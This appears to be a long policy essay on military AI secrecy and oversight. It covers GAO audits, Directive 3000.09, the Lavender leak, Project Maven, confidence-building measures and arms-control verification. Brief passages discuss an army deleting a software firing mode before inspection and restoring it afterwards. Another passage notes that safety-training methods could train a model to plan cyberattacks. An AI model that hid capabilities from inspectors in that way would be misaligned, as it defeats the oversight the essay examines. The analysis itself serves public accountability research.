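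Secrecy also changes how a project settles its disputes. An engineer who loses an argument in an open project can appeal to outside experts. A secret project has few people to appeal to, so the side with more influence tends to win, or the side whose answer spares a senior official embarrassment. Kantrowitz thought a project making small improvements to a known technology could survive this. An ambitious project might not, because it usually has to abandon several wrong approaches before it finds one that works.

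His other main charge was that secrecy protects waste. Officials who never have to justify their decisions to outsiders have less reason to make defensible ones. They tolerate delays, favour their friends and carry these habits into the next secret project, and the people who should catch them also work in secret.

Kantrowitz thought secrecy could work for a short time in an emergency, because an open society's scientists would still have the habits of open debate and the emergency itself would discourage abuse. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in about three years, fits this description. He expected damage if the secrecy outlasted the emergency.

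### Whether secret institutions decline

Defenders of secrecy also cite the Manhattan Project. Before it began, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues in the United States to stop publishing some of their work on nuclear fission. One unpublished result showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite wouldn't work and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. But this secrecy was brief and came in an emergency, so Kantrowitz could accept it.

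The US National Security Agency (NSA) is a harder case for him, because it has worked in secret since 1952. Differential cryptanalysis is a way of breaking ciphers by studying how small changes to a message affect its encrypted form. Academic researchers published it around 1990, but the NSA and IBM had known about it since at least the mid-1970s. After more than 20 years of secrecy, the NSA was therefore about 15 years ahead of the open literature. But it had few academic competitors for much of that time, and IBM's researchers had found the method independently.

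The disagreement is over whether the harm from secrecy grows over time. Suppose secrecy adds 20 units a year to the value of a programme and does 5 units of damage in the first year. If the damage stays at 5 units a year, the programme should remain secret indefinitely. If it rises by 5 every year, it matches the yearly benefit in the fourth year and exceeds it from the fifth. By the end of the seventh year, the total damage equals the total benefit.

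Kantrowitz gave few examples to show that the damage grows. The NSA and the big defence contractors have done secret work for decades without any obvious decline. This is only weak evidence against him, since a secret organisation can publicise its successes and hide its failures, and larger budgets might have made up for worse management. Open programmes also waste money. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes a US Army contract with Microsoft for AI-assisted headsets. The contract was worth up to $22 billion and never produced an effective prototype, though the public knew about it throughout.

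The claim that secret organisations inevitably decay is therefore unproven. It is much easier to believe that secrecy does some steady harm by limiting criticism, and this weaker claim is enough to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a particular fact secret.

### Feedback without customers or courts

Private companies also develop products in secret, and many do well, but their customers eventually use the products. Sullivan, the West Point law professor, argues that civilian AI improves partly because other people notice its mistakes. When a chatbot invents a legal precedent, the judge finds out, and when a hiring program discriminates, the rejected applicants can sue. If a targeting program marks a farmer's tractor as a tank, the farmer has no such way to alert the programmers.

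Armies often can't tell how accurate their own strikes were. The site may be impossible to visit, and analysts tend to see what they expect. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Officers also have career reasons to record a strike as a success. Suppose 10 of every 100 strikes hit the wrong target, and investigators can confirm only 3 of those mistakes. If the army counts the other 97 strikes as correct, it will report an accuracy of 97 per cent instead of 90, and may train the next version of the program on seven mistakes labelled as successes.

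Secrecy causes only part of this problem, because openness wouldn't help an army that doesn't know what it hit. But classification stops independent researchers from checking the data, and the state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence from a court. If an army published the time and place of each strike, hospitals, relatives and journalists could compare the list with what they knew.

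War also provides feedback that Sullivan underrates. Under a programme called "Test in Ukraine", foreign arms makers send weapons to the front and learn almost at once how they performed. Sullivan objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer if the weapons fail. He is right about who takes the risk, but the programme also corrects weapons faster than most markets correct products. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones from American start-ups proved error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam in Ukraine, which made only limited use of them.

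Soldiers quickly learn whether a weapon works for them, but much less about whether it hit the right people. In peacetime, an army learns little about either. Sullivan's argument is therefore strongest for programs that an army has never used in a long war, and for errors that harm only civilians.

### The one-way mirror

In November 2024, as leading American AI companies began offering services to the US military, one critic compared military secrecy to the one-way mirror in an interrogation room. Armed forces can read and use what civilian researchers publish, but the researchers can't see what the armed forces do with it. The comparison came from cryptography, where the NSA adopted public advances while keeping its own secret.

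The critic concluded that the best secret AI must be at least as capable as the best public AI, since a secret programme can add its own discoveries to everyone else's. The critic also concluded that secret programmes can use public research on making AI safe. The techniques that train a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack can also train it to plan one, and without a leak the public would never learn that an army had done this.

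The first conclusion assumes that armed forces can use public research as soon as it appears. The January 2026 strategy ordered the Pentagon to deploy new commercial models within 30 days, which suggests that the Pentagon had been slower. The second conclusion is right about what could happen, but it also implies that outsiders cannot tell whether it has happened.

Secret programmes also sometimes let civilians benefit from what they know. In the 1970s the NSA and IBM used their knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to strengthen DES, an encryption standard for civilian use. But they didn't explain why the design was strong. FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, turned out to be weak against the same method, which its designers had no way of knowing about.

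If a military project can read all public research, as the critic described, it isn't cut off from science, and that also weakens part of Kantrowitz's case. When the project uses a commercial model, millions of civilians test that model every day. But it loses outside criticism of the parts it adds, such as combat data, the threshold for marking a target and the instructions to operators.

The supplier may not be able to help with those parts. Anthropic couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used Claude, so it couldn't look for patterns in the model's military mistakes. Toh and Ayoub warn that the Pentagon may also lack the data it needs to check and monitor these systems, because companies own many of them. The Pentagon may then see failures it can't explain, while the company that understands the model can't study them.

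### What congressional auditors found

The most detailed recent evidence on how the Pentagon manages its AI comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviews what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, which consists of six tenets from 2021, on matters such as oversight and testing, and a 2022 plan that divides the work into 64 efforts. Officials told GAO that the department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026.

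ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected AI project each, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Most officials who answered said their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. KJZZ reports the survey's less reassuring results, and Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) gives the number of unfinished efforts.

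| Finding | Number | Why it needs care |
|---|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 | A careful team finds more risks |
| Officials who said their project's requirements didn't align with the tenets | 4 of 10 | Some projects were at an early stage |
| Officials who didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 of 10 | Someone else may have known |
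| Filled posts in the Responsible AI Division, February 2026 | 3 of 10 | Other offices also oversee AI |
| Unfinished efforts, April 2026 | 29 of 64 | Some efforts matter more than others |

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the four officials in the second result said no requirements for their project matched the tenets, which is a larger gap than falling short of one tenet. They broke no rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in an article carried by KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo and aren't binding instructions.

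These numbers can't show how common the problems are. GAO didn't draw the ten projects at random, and even if it had, four in ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent. GAO also asked officials about procedures, so the survey can't show whether the systems work. And GAO didn't compare secret projects with open ones, so the survey doesn't test Kantrowitz's theory.

The findings about staff and coordination are firmer, because they concern the whole department. A council meant to help parts of the Pentagon solve problems with Responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of the ten parts said more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period, and six said that sharing tools and lessons would help. This looks like the isolation Kantrowitz described, but the cause was apparently neglect. The officials in charge said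 they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, and were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being restructured.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations, since operators learn from testing where a system fails. If he is right, vacancies in this division are a military problem as well as an ethical one.

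### What the public would be agreeing to

Even a secret program that worked perfectly could lack public consent. Toh and Ayoub argue that the Pentagon often hides even basic facts about its AI from Congress and the public, including what kinds of systems it is adopting and whether they are safe. They add that the Pentagon has cut back on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians, while AI vendors have gained influence over how the government buys and tests AI.

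The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems" for fiscal 2026, but a legislator can't tell from this figure how much the country spends on military AI. It includes a good deal of drone hardware and leaves out AI for surveillance and for predicting repairs. Civilian agencies have to list their uses of AI, and at the 11 agencies covered by GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the number of listed uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The Pentagon is exempt from that requirement, and Toh and Ayoub write that its inventories are secret.

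Voters can judge whether a person should approve each strike, or how many civilian deaths a campaign should be allowed to cause, without seeing or understanding the software. Sullivan shows why military lawyers can't settle the second question alone. The law of war asks a commander to weigh the civilian harm expected from each strike against that strike's military advantage. If an army makes 50 strikes a year and expects each to kill two civilians, it expects 100 deaths. If AI helps it find and strike 500 lawful targets, it expects 1,000, yet a lawyer who reviews the strikes one by one may find them all acceptable. Nobody has decided that the larger total is acceptable, and the public can't object to it if it is secret.

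### Google and Project Maven

The public sometimes learns about military AI because the people who build it talk. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven with Google, Palantir and other companies to identify people and objects in drone footage and satellite images. The Pentagon had announced the project but did not disclose Google's role, which reporters revealed in March 2018 after Google employees had discussed it among themselves. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

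The protest by Google's staff changed who supplied the software, at least for some years, but did not stop the armed forces from using it. Other companies continued the work, and Maven has become one of the Pentagon's main systems. Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025 and won one of the Pentagon's $200 million contracts that summer.

Disclosure by staff is also a poor substitute for public consent. Google's engineers didn't represent American voters, and they knew only their own part of the project. But they started a public argument about AI and targeting, which the Pentagon had not done. Announcing the project earlier might also have helped the Pentagon, which would have learned how Google's staff felt before relying on them.

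Governments that depend on civilian engineers should expect this to happen again. If each of 100 engineers has a 1 per cent chance of talking to a reporter in a given year, the secret has a 37 per cent chance of lasting the year.

### Whether cleared overseers are enough

Many people who want accountability still oppose public disclosure. They argue that inspectors and elected legislators with access to secret material can check the armed forces on the public's behalf without informing an enemy. For some systems, this is the only possible outside check. Publishing the software flaws that a cyber agent exploits would make the agent useless, but an inspector can read the list of flaws and ask whether any of them are in a hospital's network.

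Such inspections can also produce public information. In February 2022 GAO gave the government a sensitive report on the Pentagon's AI plans, then published a version without the details the Pentagon considered sensitive. The Pentagon accepted all seven recommendations. Inspectors can also verify that officials have fixed a problem, which the public can't do. In the redacted report *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, the Pentagon's inspector general closed one recommendation after checking the correction and left another open until the office had acted on it.

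But inspectors can only recommend changes. GAO (2023) found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, and asked it to set a timeline for doing so. Nearly three years later, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on that advice. Software can also change faster than inspectors can review it. In 2024, a Senate committee asked for the October 2026 review, before the Pentagon adopted its AI-first strategy or signed its contracts with the four AI companies.

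The executive can also weaken its own inspectors. The Pentagon's office for operational testing checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractors' support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year. Staffing later recovered in part, but GAO concluded in 2026 that the office would struggle to oversee testing if the shortages continued. Some of the remaining officers had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Even a legislator with a security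 clearance would not find such faults in classified records, because nobody would have recorded them.

Legislators can also have too much to read. Congress required 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020 (Fortune, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says AI can now draft a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. This saves the Pentagon work, but it doesn't give the committees more time to notice what a report leaves out.

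Even a well-informed legislator may be unable to do much with a secret. From 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of a surveillance law and that Americans would be angry if they knew, but the senators couldn't say what the interpretation was. The public learned in June 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA was collecting the phone records of most Americans. Congress ended that programme two years later. A senator can legally read a secret into the record, as Mike Gravel did with the Pentagon Papers in 1971, but one who does can expect to lose the trust of colleagues and perhaps access to other classified information.

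The intelligence committees knew about the phone records and most of their members accepted the programme, so defenders of closed oversight could say that it worked in this case. But the vote changed once the public knew, so the committees' acceptance was a poor guide to what voters would accept. The same could be true of a rule that lets software choose targets. A cleared committee can check whether the army follows the rule, but voters can't object to it unless it is public.

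Legislators sometimes raise concerns about military AI publicly without revealing secrets. On 21 September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that agencies under the Pentagon's oversight seemed to be putting rapid adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. They could say this publicly partly because the Pentagon had published most of its AI strategy. If the strategy had been secret, they would have been in much the same position as Wyden and Udall.

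## Forms of partial disclosure, and whether they can be believed

Governments that disclose anything about their military AI mostly publish rules. In the United States, which publishes more than most, an outsider can learn how officials are supposed to approve an autonomous weapon, but not which weapons they have approved.

### What the United States discloses

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09. The central requirement of the January 2023 version is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Officials decide what level is appropriate. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon, then approve it again before the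 armed forces field it (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision made the procedure clearer and gave officials a flowchart to follow, but added no major new limits.

The Pentagon has said much less about the results of its weapon reviews. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. The directive doesn't cover cyber systems. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, says in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies govern those.

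Congress has since required the Pentagon to send it some of the results. *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a section of the defence act for fiscal 2025, requires annual reports to the congressional defence committees from 2025 to 2029. Each must list the weapons that officials have approved, turned down or excused from review, and those still under review. The reports must be unclassified, though they may have a classified annex, and the section doesn't require anyone to publish them. Although its title mentions deployment, the section doesn't require the Pentagon to say where a weapon is in use, how well it works or what has gone wrong. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, from the next year's act, gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell the same committees about any waiver of the directive, including the reason, a description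 of the weapon and how long the waiver should last.

Much of the military AI in use probably falls outside these lists. TR-1, the invented program that marks armoured vehicles in drone video, leaves the decision to fire to an operator, so it isn't an autonomous weapon and the committees wouldn't learn of it from these reports. The same seems true of Maven, as long as people approve its targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) suggests treating a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would require a new definition of autonomous weapons and presumably make the lists longer.

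On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. Readers who rely on the 2023 text may need to check whether a newer version has replaced it.

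Regular revision informs the public only if the Pentagon publishes each version, and it doesn't always publish even unclassified rules. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. The document isn't classified, but the newest public version dates from 2018. A new chapter foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

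Both statements can be true, since the chapter is about the future and the official described the present. But someone who heard only the official would have a poor idea of where the Pentagon is heading. It is also odd to keep this from the public, because disclosing a general rule about human approval gives an enemy no flaw to exploit.

The White House budget office (OMB)'s *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also leaves the Pentagon exempt from the government's public list of AI uses. Other agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, according to FedScoop. In its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), the Pentagon says an act of Congress exempts it, but that it keeps an internal inventory and is still committed to transparency.

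This exemption is broader than security requires, since it covers software for payroll and repairs as well as weapons. OMB already lets agencies report common commercial products in bulk. The Pentagon could do the same for its office software, publish most of the entries for logistics and medicine, and withhold the rest.

### What Britain and China publish

British practice is similar to American practice, but with less reporting to the legislature. The Ministry of Defence published its policy on military AI in 2022 and a more detailed directive, JSP 936, in November 2024. In the policy, the ministry opposes AI weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as vague as the American "appropriate levels". Britain must also review the legality of each new weapon under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The ministry has described how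 it conducts these reviews but doesn't publish them, and no British law requires an annual list of the autonomous weapons it has approved or refused.

China publishes more about its positions on military AI than about its procedures. In a December 2021 paper for members of the conventional weapons treaty, it urged states, especially the major powers, to be prudent about military AI and to keep weapons under human control. It has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09 showing which officials approve a weapon and what tests it must pass. Foreign analysts learn more from the army's procurement requests. Marijan notes that democracies generally disclose more than authoritarian states, though the quality of their disclosures varies considerably.

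### What a leak revealed about Lavender

The most detailed public account of AI in targeting came from a leak. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 of them. After a check of a sample found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, the officers said, they often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

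One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli army replied that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Part of this dispute is about words, since people may call a program that ranks people either AI or a database, but whether analysts examined each target is a question of fact. A later paper, *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025), points out that Israel hasn't disclosed its procedures, so outsiders can't tell how representative the officers' accounts are.

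The army could probably settle the question from its own records, if they show when an analyst opened and approved each file. Review times are sensitive during a war, but the army could show them to an independent inspector immediately and publish them after the war.

The leak was also a poor form of disclosure from the army's point of view. Abraham's article described signs that the system reportedly looked for, such as changing phones often, and details like these help militants hide. With a planned disclosure of the approval rule, the army could have given the public more of the information that concerned it while revealing less about the software to Hamas.

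### Proposals for saying more

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notifying a rival or exchanging information, that lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted several after the Cuban missile crisis, starting with a hotline between their leaders in 1963. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre for the American think tank CNAS, lists possible equivalents for military AI as a starting point for research and gives the drawbacks of each.

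In her January 2025 framework, Marijan says armies should record what data they trained a system on, train the people who use it, monitor it in service and reassess it after each update. She also wants states to exchange their policies and some technical information, alongside a binding treaty with clear prohibitions. She accepts that many systems will stay secret and hopes for what she calls "translucency" in the uses that matter most to other states. Disclosure depends on the internal measures, because an army that hasn't recorded how it tested a system has little to disclose about it.

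The table sets out the main proposals from Horowitz and Scharre and from Marijan, along with the publication of legal reviews.

| Measure | What a state reveals | To whom | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test procedures | Who tests a system, in what conditions, and when it needs a new test | The public | Rivals may learn to build more reliable weapons |
| Legal reviews | A weapon's intended use, its limits and the verdict | The public or a legislature | An enemy may learn where the army won't use it |
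| Rules of the road | How uncrewed craft will behave near other forces | Rivals | Less freedom to surprise or harass |
| Incident notices | What happened, and that nobody intended it | The state affected | Exposes a fault |
| Markings | Whether a craft is controlling itself | Anyone nearby | An enemy can adapt its tactics |
| Off-limits areas | Where autonomous systems won't go | Rivals | Gives up their use there |
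| Annual registry | Doctrine, types of system, safeguards and near misses | All states | Shows priorities and gaps |

Test procedures are among the least risky things to publish. For TR-1, the army could announce that a separate team tests each version in rain, fog and darkness, and that the program needs a new certificate before it moves to another climate. This would not reveal how many tanks TR-1 misses. Marijan recommends such certificates because a system that works in Ukraine may fail in a desert, though she expects states to keep the details to themselves. Horowitz and Scharre's main worry is that a rival that learns to test properly will have weapons that are more effective as well as less prone to accidents. A government has to decide which of these effects matters more. Sharing an outline of the procedure, without the technical methods, reduces the problem.

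Publishing legal reviews is riskier. If the review of an armed TR-1 said that it was lawful only in open country, an enemy would park its tanks in villages. As CNAS notes, the United States encourages other countries to conduct such reviews but doesn't share its own. An army could instead publish how many reviews it completed, how long they took and how many weapons it rejected. These figures would be more useful now that the Pentagon wants faster reviews. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces an announcement that legal reviews of anti-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need. Under the same policy, the services are not to repeat a safety review unless "a material change creates a new risk". The definition of "material" will largely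 determine how often software that changes every month gets a new safety review, and the Pentagon could publish that definition without helping an enemy defeat its drones.

Rules of the road have the best precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other, to prevent collisions and harassment that might start a fight. Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous aircraft and vessels. Its great advantage is that other states can observe what a drone does even though they can't read its code. If the rule requires uncrewed boats to stay at least 500 metres from foreign warships, a warship's crew can check the distance by radar.

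Another proposal is for a state to announce by itself that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired on first. If every state did this and meant it, none of these craft would start a fight. But such rules are fragile when obeying them is dangerous. In the First World War, the old law on capturing merchant ships required submarines to surface, where they were easy to sink, and crews soon stopped following it. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements about encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. Partial success can still save lives. When India and China fought on their border in 2020 despite their agreements, both sides mostly avoided firearms, which probably kept deaths down.

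Markings are less promising. A light or radio signal could show that a craft is controlling itself, so that others don't mistake its rigid behavior for a threat. But an army can send that signal whether or not the craft is autonomous. If rivals keep their distance from autonomous boats because the boats might return fire automatically, the army has a reason to mark its piloted boats as autonomous. Horowitz and Scharre add that even operators have misunderstood what mode their own machines were in, and that a signal other people trust but misread could be worse than none.

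Geographic limits are easy to monitor but hard to agree on. A stray drone is usually most dangerous in areas that two states claim, and a state may fear that keeping its drones out will look like giving up its claim.

Incident notices would go privately to the affected state, which in most cases already knows that something happened but can't tell whether it was deliberate. Suppose an army's drones stray over a border by accident about once a year. If these accidents are independent, the chance of three or more in a given month is about 1 in 11,000, so a neighbour that counts three has good reason to doubt that they were accidents. But one faulty update can send a whole fleet off course in the same week, and the neighbour would then suspect an attack when the cause was a bug. A notice that identifies the fault would be more convincing, though it would also tell the neighbour how to make the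 drones stray again. As with public incident reports, the technical explanation can wait until after the repair.

In *Trust by Design?*, Marijan proposes a voluntary registry, perhaps run by the UN, to which states would send annual reports on their military AI. She expects that as more states join, pressure on the others will grow. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, her model for the registry, gives some reason to doubt this. More than 100 governments a year reported to it in the early 2000s, but far fewer did by the late 2010s, so pressure to take part was apparently not enough to keep many of them reporting.

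### Why statements about software prove little

Most of these measures begin with a government's statement, which may be weak evidence. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that TR-1 has a hidden mode that lets it fire by itself, and the army then announces that it has no such mode. An army without a hidden mode would certainly say this, but an army with one would also say it perhaps 90 per cent of the time. The announcement should therefore raise the rival's confidence that there is no hidden mode only from 50 per cent to about 53. If the army offered evidence that only 10 per cent of armies with a hidden mode could fake, that confidence would rise to about 91 per cent.

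Nuclear weapons inspectors could often get such evidence by taking measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), by two researchers at an American national laboratory, gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart without opening them by using a detector to measure the neutrons they gave off.

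Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that other experts would accept as conclusive. Even a perfect prediction would apply only to the version the inspector saw. Hiding an SS-20 meant moving a missile weighing tens of tonnes, whereas an army could delete TR-1's firing mode before an inspection and restore it that evening.

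### The inspection that gives too much away

States rarely agree to let inspectors return whenever they like and read everything, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) explains why. Rivals would often both be better off if they armed less, but each needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other isn't cheating. Inspections may also reveal where those forces are weak. A state refuses if it thinks revealing this would endanger it more than the agreement would help.

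Suppose the army that owns TR-1 values an agreement to keep it from firing by itself at 5, before any loss from inspections. The army's rival will sign only if inspectors have at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a hidden firing mode.

| What inspectors may do | Chance of catching a hidden firing mode | Loss to the inspected army |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the drone from outside | 10% | 0.5 |
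| Watch a test flight | 40% | 2 |
| Read the software | 90% | 8 |

Only an inspection that read the software would satisfy the rival, but the army would lose more from it than it gained from the agreement. If satellites could catch 80 per cent of violations at a loss of 1, as they might for large missile launchers, the two states could agree. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites instead of visits to check their 1972 limits on long-range missiles.

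Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as one of their cases. UN inspectors looking for banned weapons also came close to the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, and according to press reports American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on them. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even after destroying most of the weapons, and its obstruction looked like proof that it still had them. A rival could just as easily misread an army's refusal to show its AI.

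In "Dual Use Deception" (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They think two features determine whether states can agree to limit one. The first is how easily inspectors can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, since they have to look very closely if they can't. The second is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, since the wider the spread, the more a close look exposes that is unrelated to the agreement. Uranium enrichment equipment can serve a power station or a bomb, but it sits in a few special plants, so inspectors can examine it without seeing much else. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail when a technology is widespread and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones.

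AI seems hard to control by treaty, because civilian and military image recognition are nearly the same and armies use similar software in offices, warehouses and weapons. This is a reason for pessimism about general limits on military AI, but less so about narrow ones. For example, a rule about how close an autonomous boat may come to a warship doesn't require anyone to tell civilian code from military code.

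An inspection could also reveal less if both states let a neutral expert read the software in a sealed room and report only whether it has a firing mode. If this cut the army's loss from 8 to 3, the agreement in the example would be worth signing. However, both states would have to trust the expert, and the army could still change the software the next day.

### What outsiders can check

Hardware is harder to change than software, so it makes better evidence. If the army wants others to believe that TR-1 can't fire, it can put the program only on small drones with no place to attach a weapon. Rivals can see this in photographs and wreckage. The promise is believable because the army gives up the chance to arm those drones quickly, which an army planning to arm them next month wouldn't want to do. This design proves nothing about the army's other drones, or about whether a drone passes TR-1's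 marks to a gun.

Records of past attacks could show whether people approved them. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to do this without publishing the records. For each attack, the army would store the video and the operator's command. It would also compute a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record, and give an outside body only the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the attack. If somebody later questioned the attack, the army would show inspectors that one record, and they would check whether it matches the fingerprint.

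Inspectors could also choose records at random. Suppose an army made 1,000 strikes and 50 of them had no human approval. Inspectors who opened 30 records, or 3 per cent of the total, would have about a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. The army might leave its worst strikes out of the system, so inspectors would need to compare the number of fingerprints with the number of strikes visible in news reports and satellite images. The records would also show that an operator gave the command and perhaps how long he looked, but not whether he thought about it. Such timings might have confirmed or refuted the claim that Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on each target.

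Some statements are believable because they embarrass whoever makes them. Ukraine's report that one of seven manufacturers had failed its drone test is more credible than its claim of a tenfold rise in hits, because a government that only wanted to impress people would have left the failure out. Reports to a legislature can also be credible, because officials who give Congress a false list of autonomous weapons risk their careers and possibly prosecution, and many people would have to keep the secret. If Congress published the unclassified part of such a report, a rival might therefore trust it more than a press release.

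None of these checks could back up a promise about what the hypothetical cyber agent won't attack, because it has no hardware to photograph and any record of its attacks would list the software flaws it exploits.

### The record of voluntary promises

States have made several promises about military AI that include no checks on compliance. The most prominent is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Marijan counts 54 states that had endorsed it by January 2025, including Britain but not China or Russia.

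The declaration calls for less openness than its supporters sometimes imply. Under its main transparency provision, a state's own defence staff should be able to understand and audit the state's systems. An army could satisfy this without telling the public or a rival anything. The endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate" information about how they carry out the declaration, but each decides what is appropriate. Canada and Portugal lead a working group on accountability and transparency, which could at least give the states a common format for what they release.

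There is little sign that endorsing the declaration has made states more open. Britain published its detailed directive a year after endorsing it, but had published its first policy before the declaration existed. The United States launched the declaration, then revised its targeting doctrine without releasing the revision. A fair test would compare what states published before and after endorsing the declaration with what similar states that didn't endorse it published, because governments that are already fairly open may be the most likely to sign.

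Promises of this kind also depend on who is in office. According to DefenseScoop, Trump's memorandum of June 2026 reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. An earlier order required suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models, which Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) interprets as a hint that the Pentagon would reconsider its own previous limits. The declaration's terms are loose enough that none of this amounts to a US withdrawal.

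The other main effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, which brings together governments, companies and researchers. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. Israel attended but didn't endorse it, and the hosts didn't invite Russia. About as many states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the Seoul summit in 2024, but China did not.

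The organisers held five regional consultations before the third summit. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that governments described real progress since 2024, such as new national strategies and better procedures for buying AI and reviewing its legality. This is encouraging, but the governments were reporting on themselves, and South Korea and Spain, two of the summits' hosts, paid for the study. Participants also said the next step was to turn principles into practice.

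Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its declaration of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine did, but the United States and China did not. Support may have fallen because the new text was more specific, though still not binding. The declaration encouraged states to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only where this was consistent with national security.

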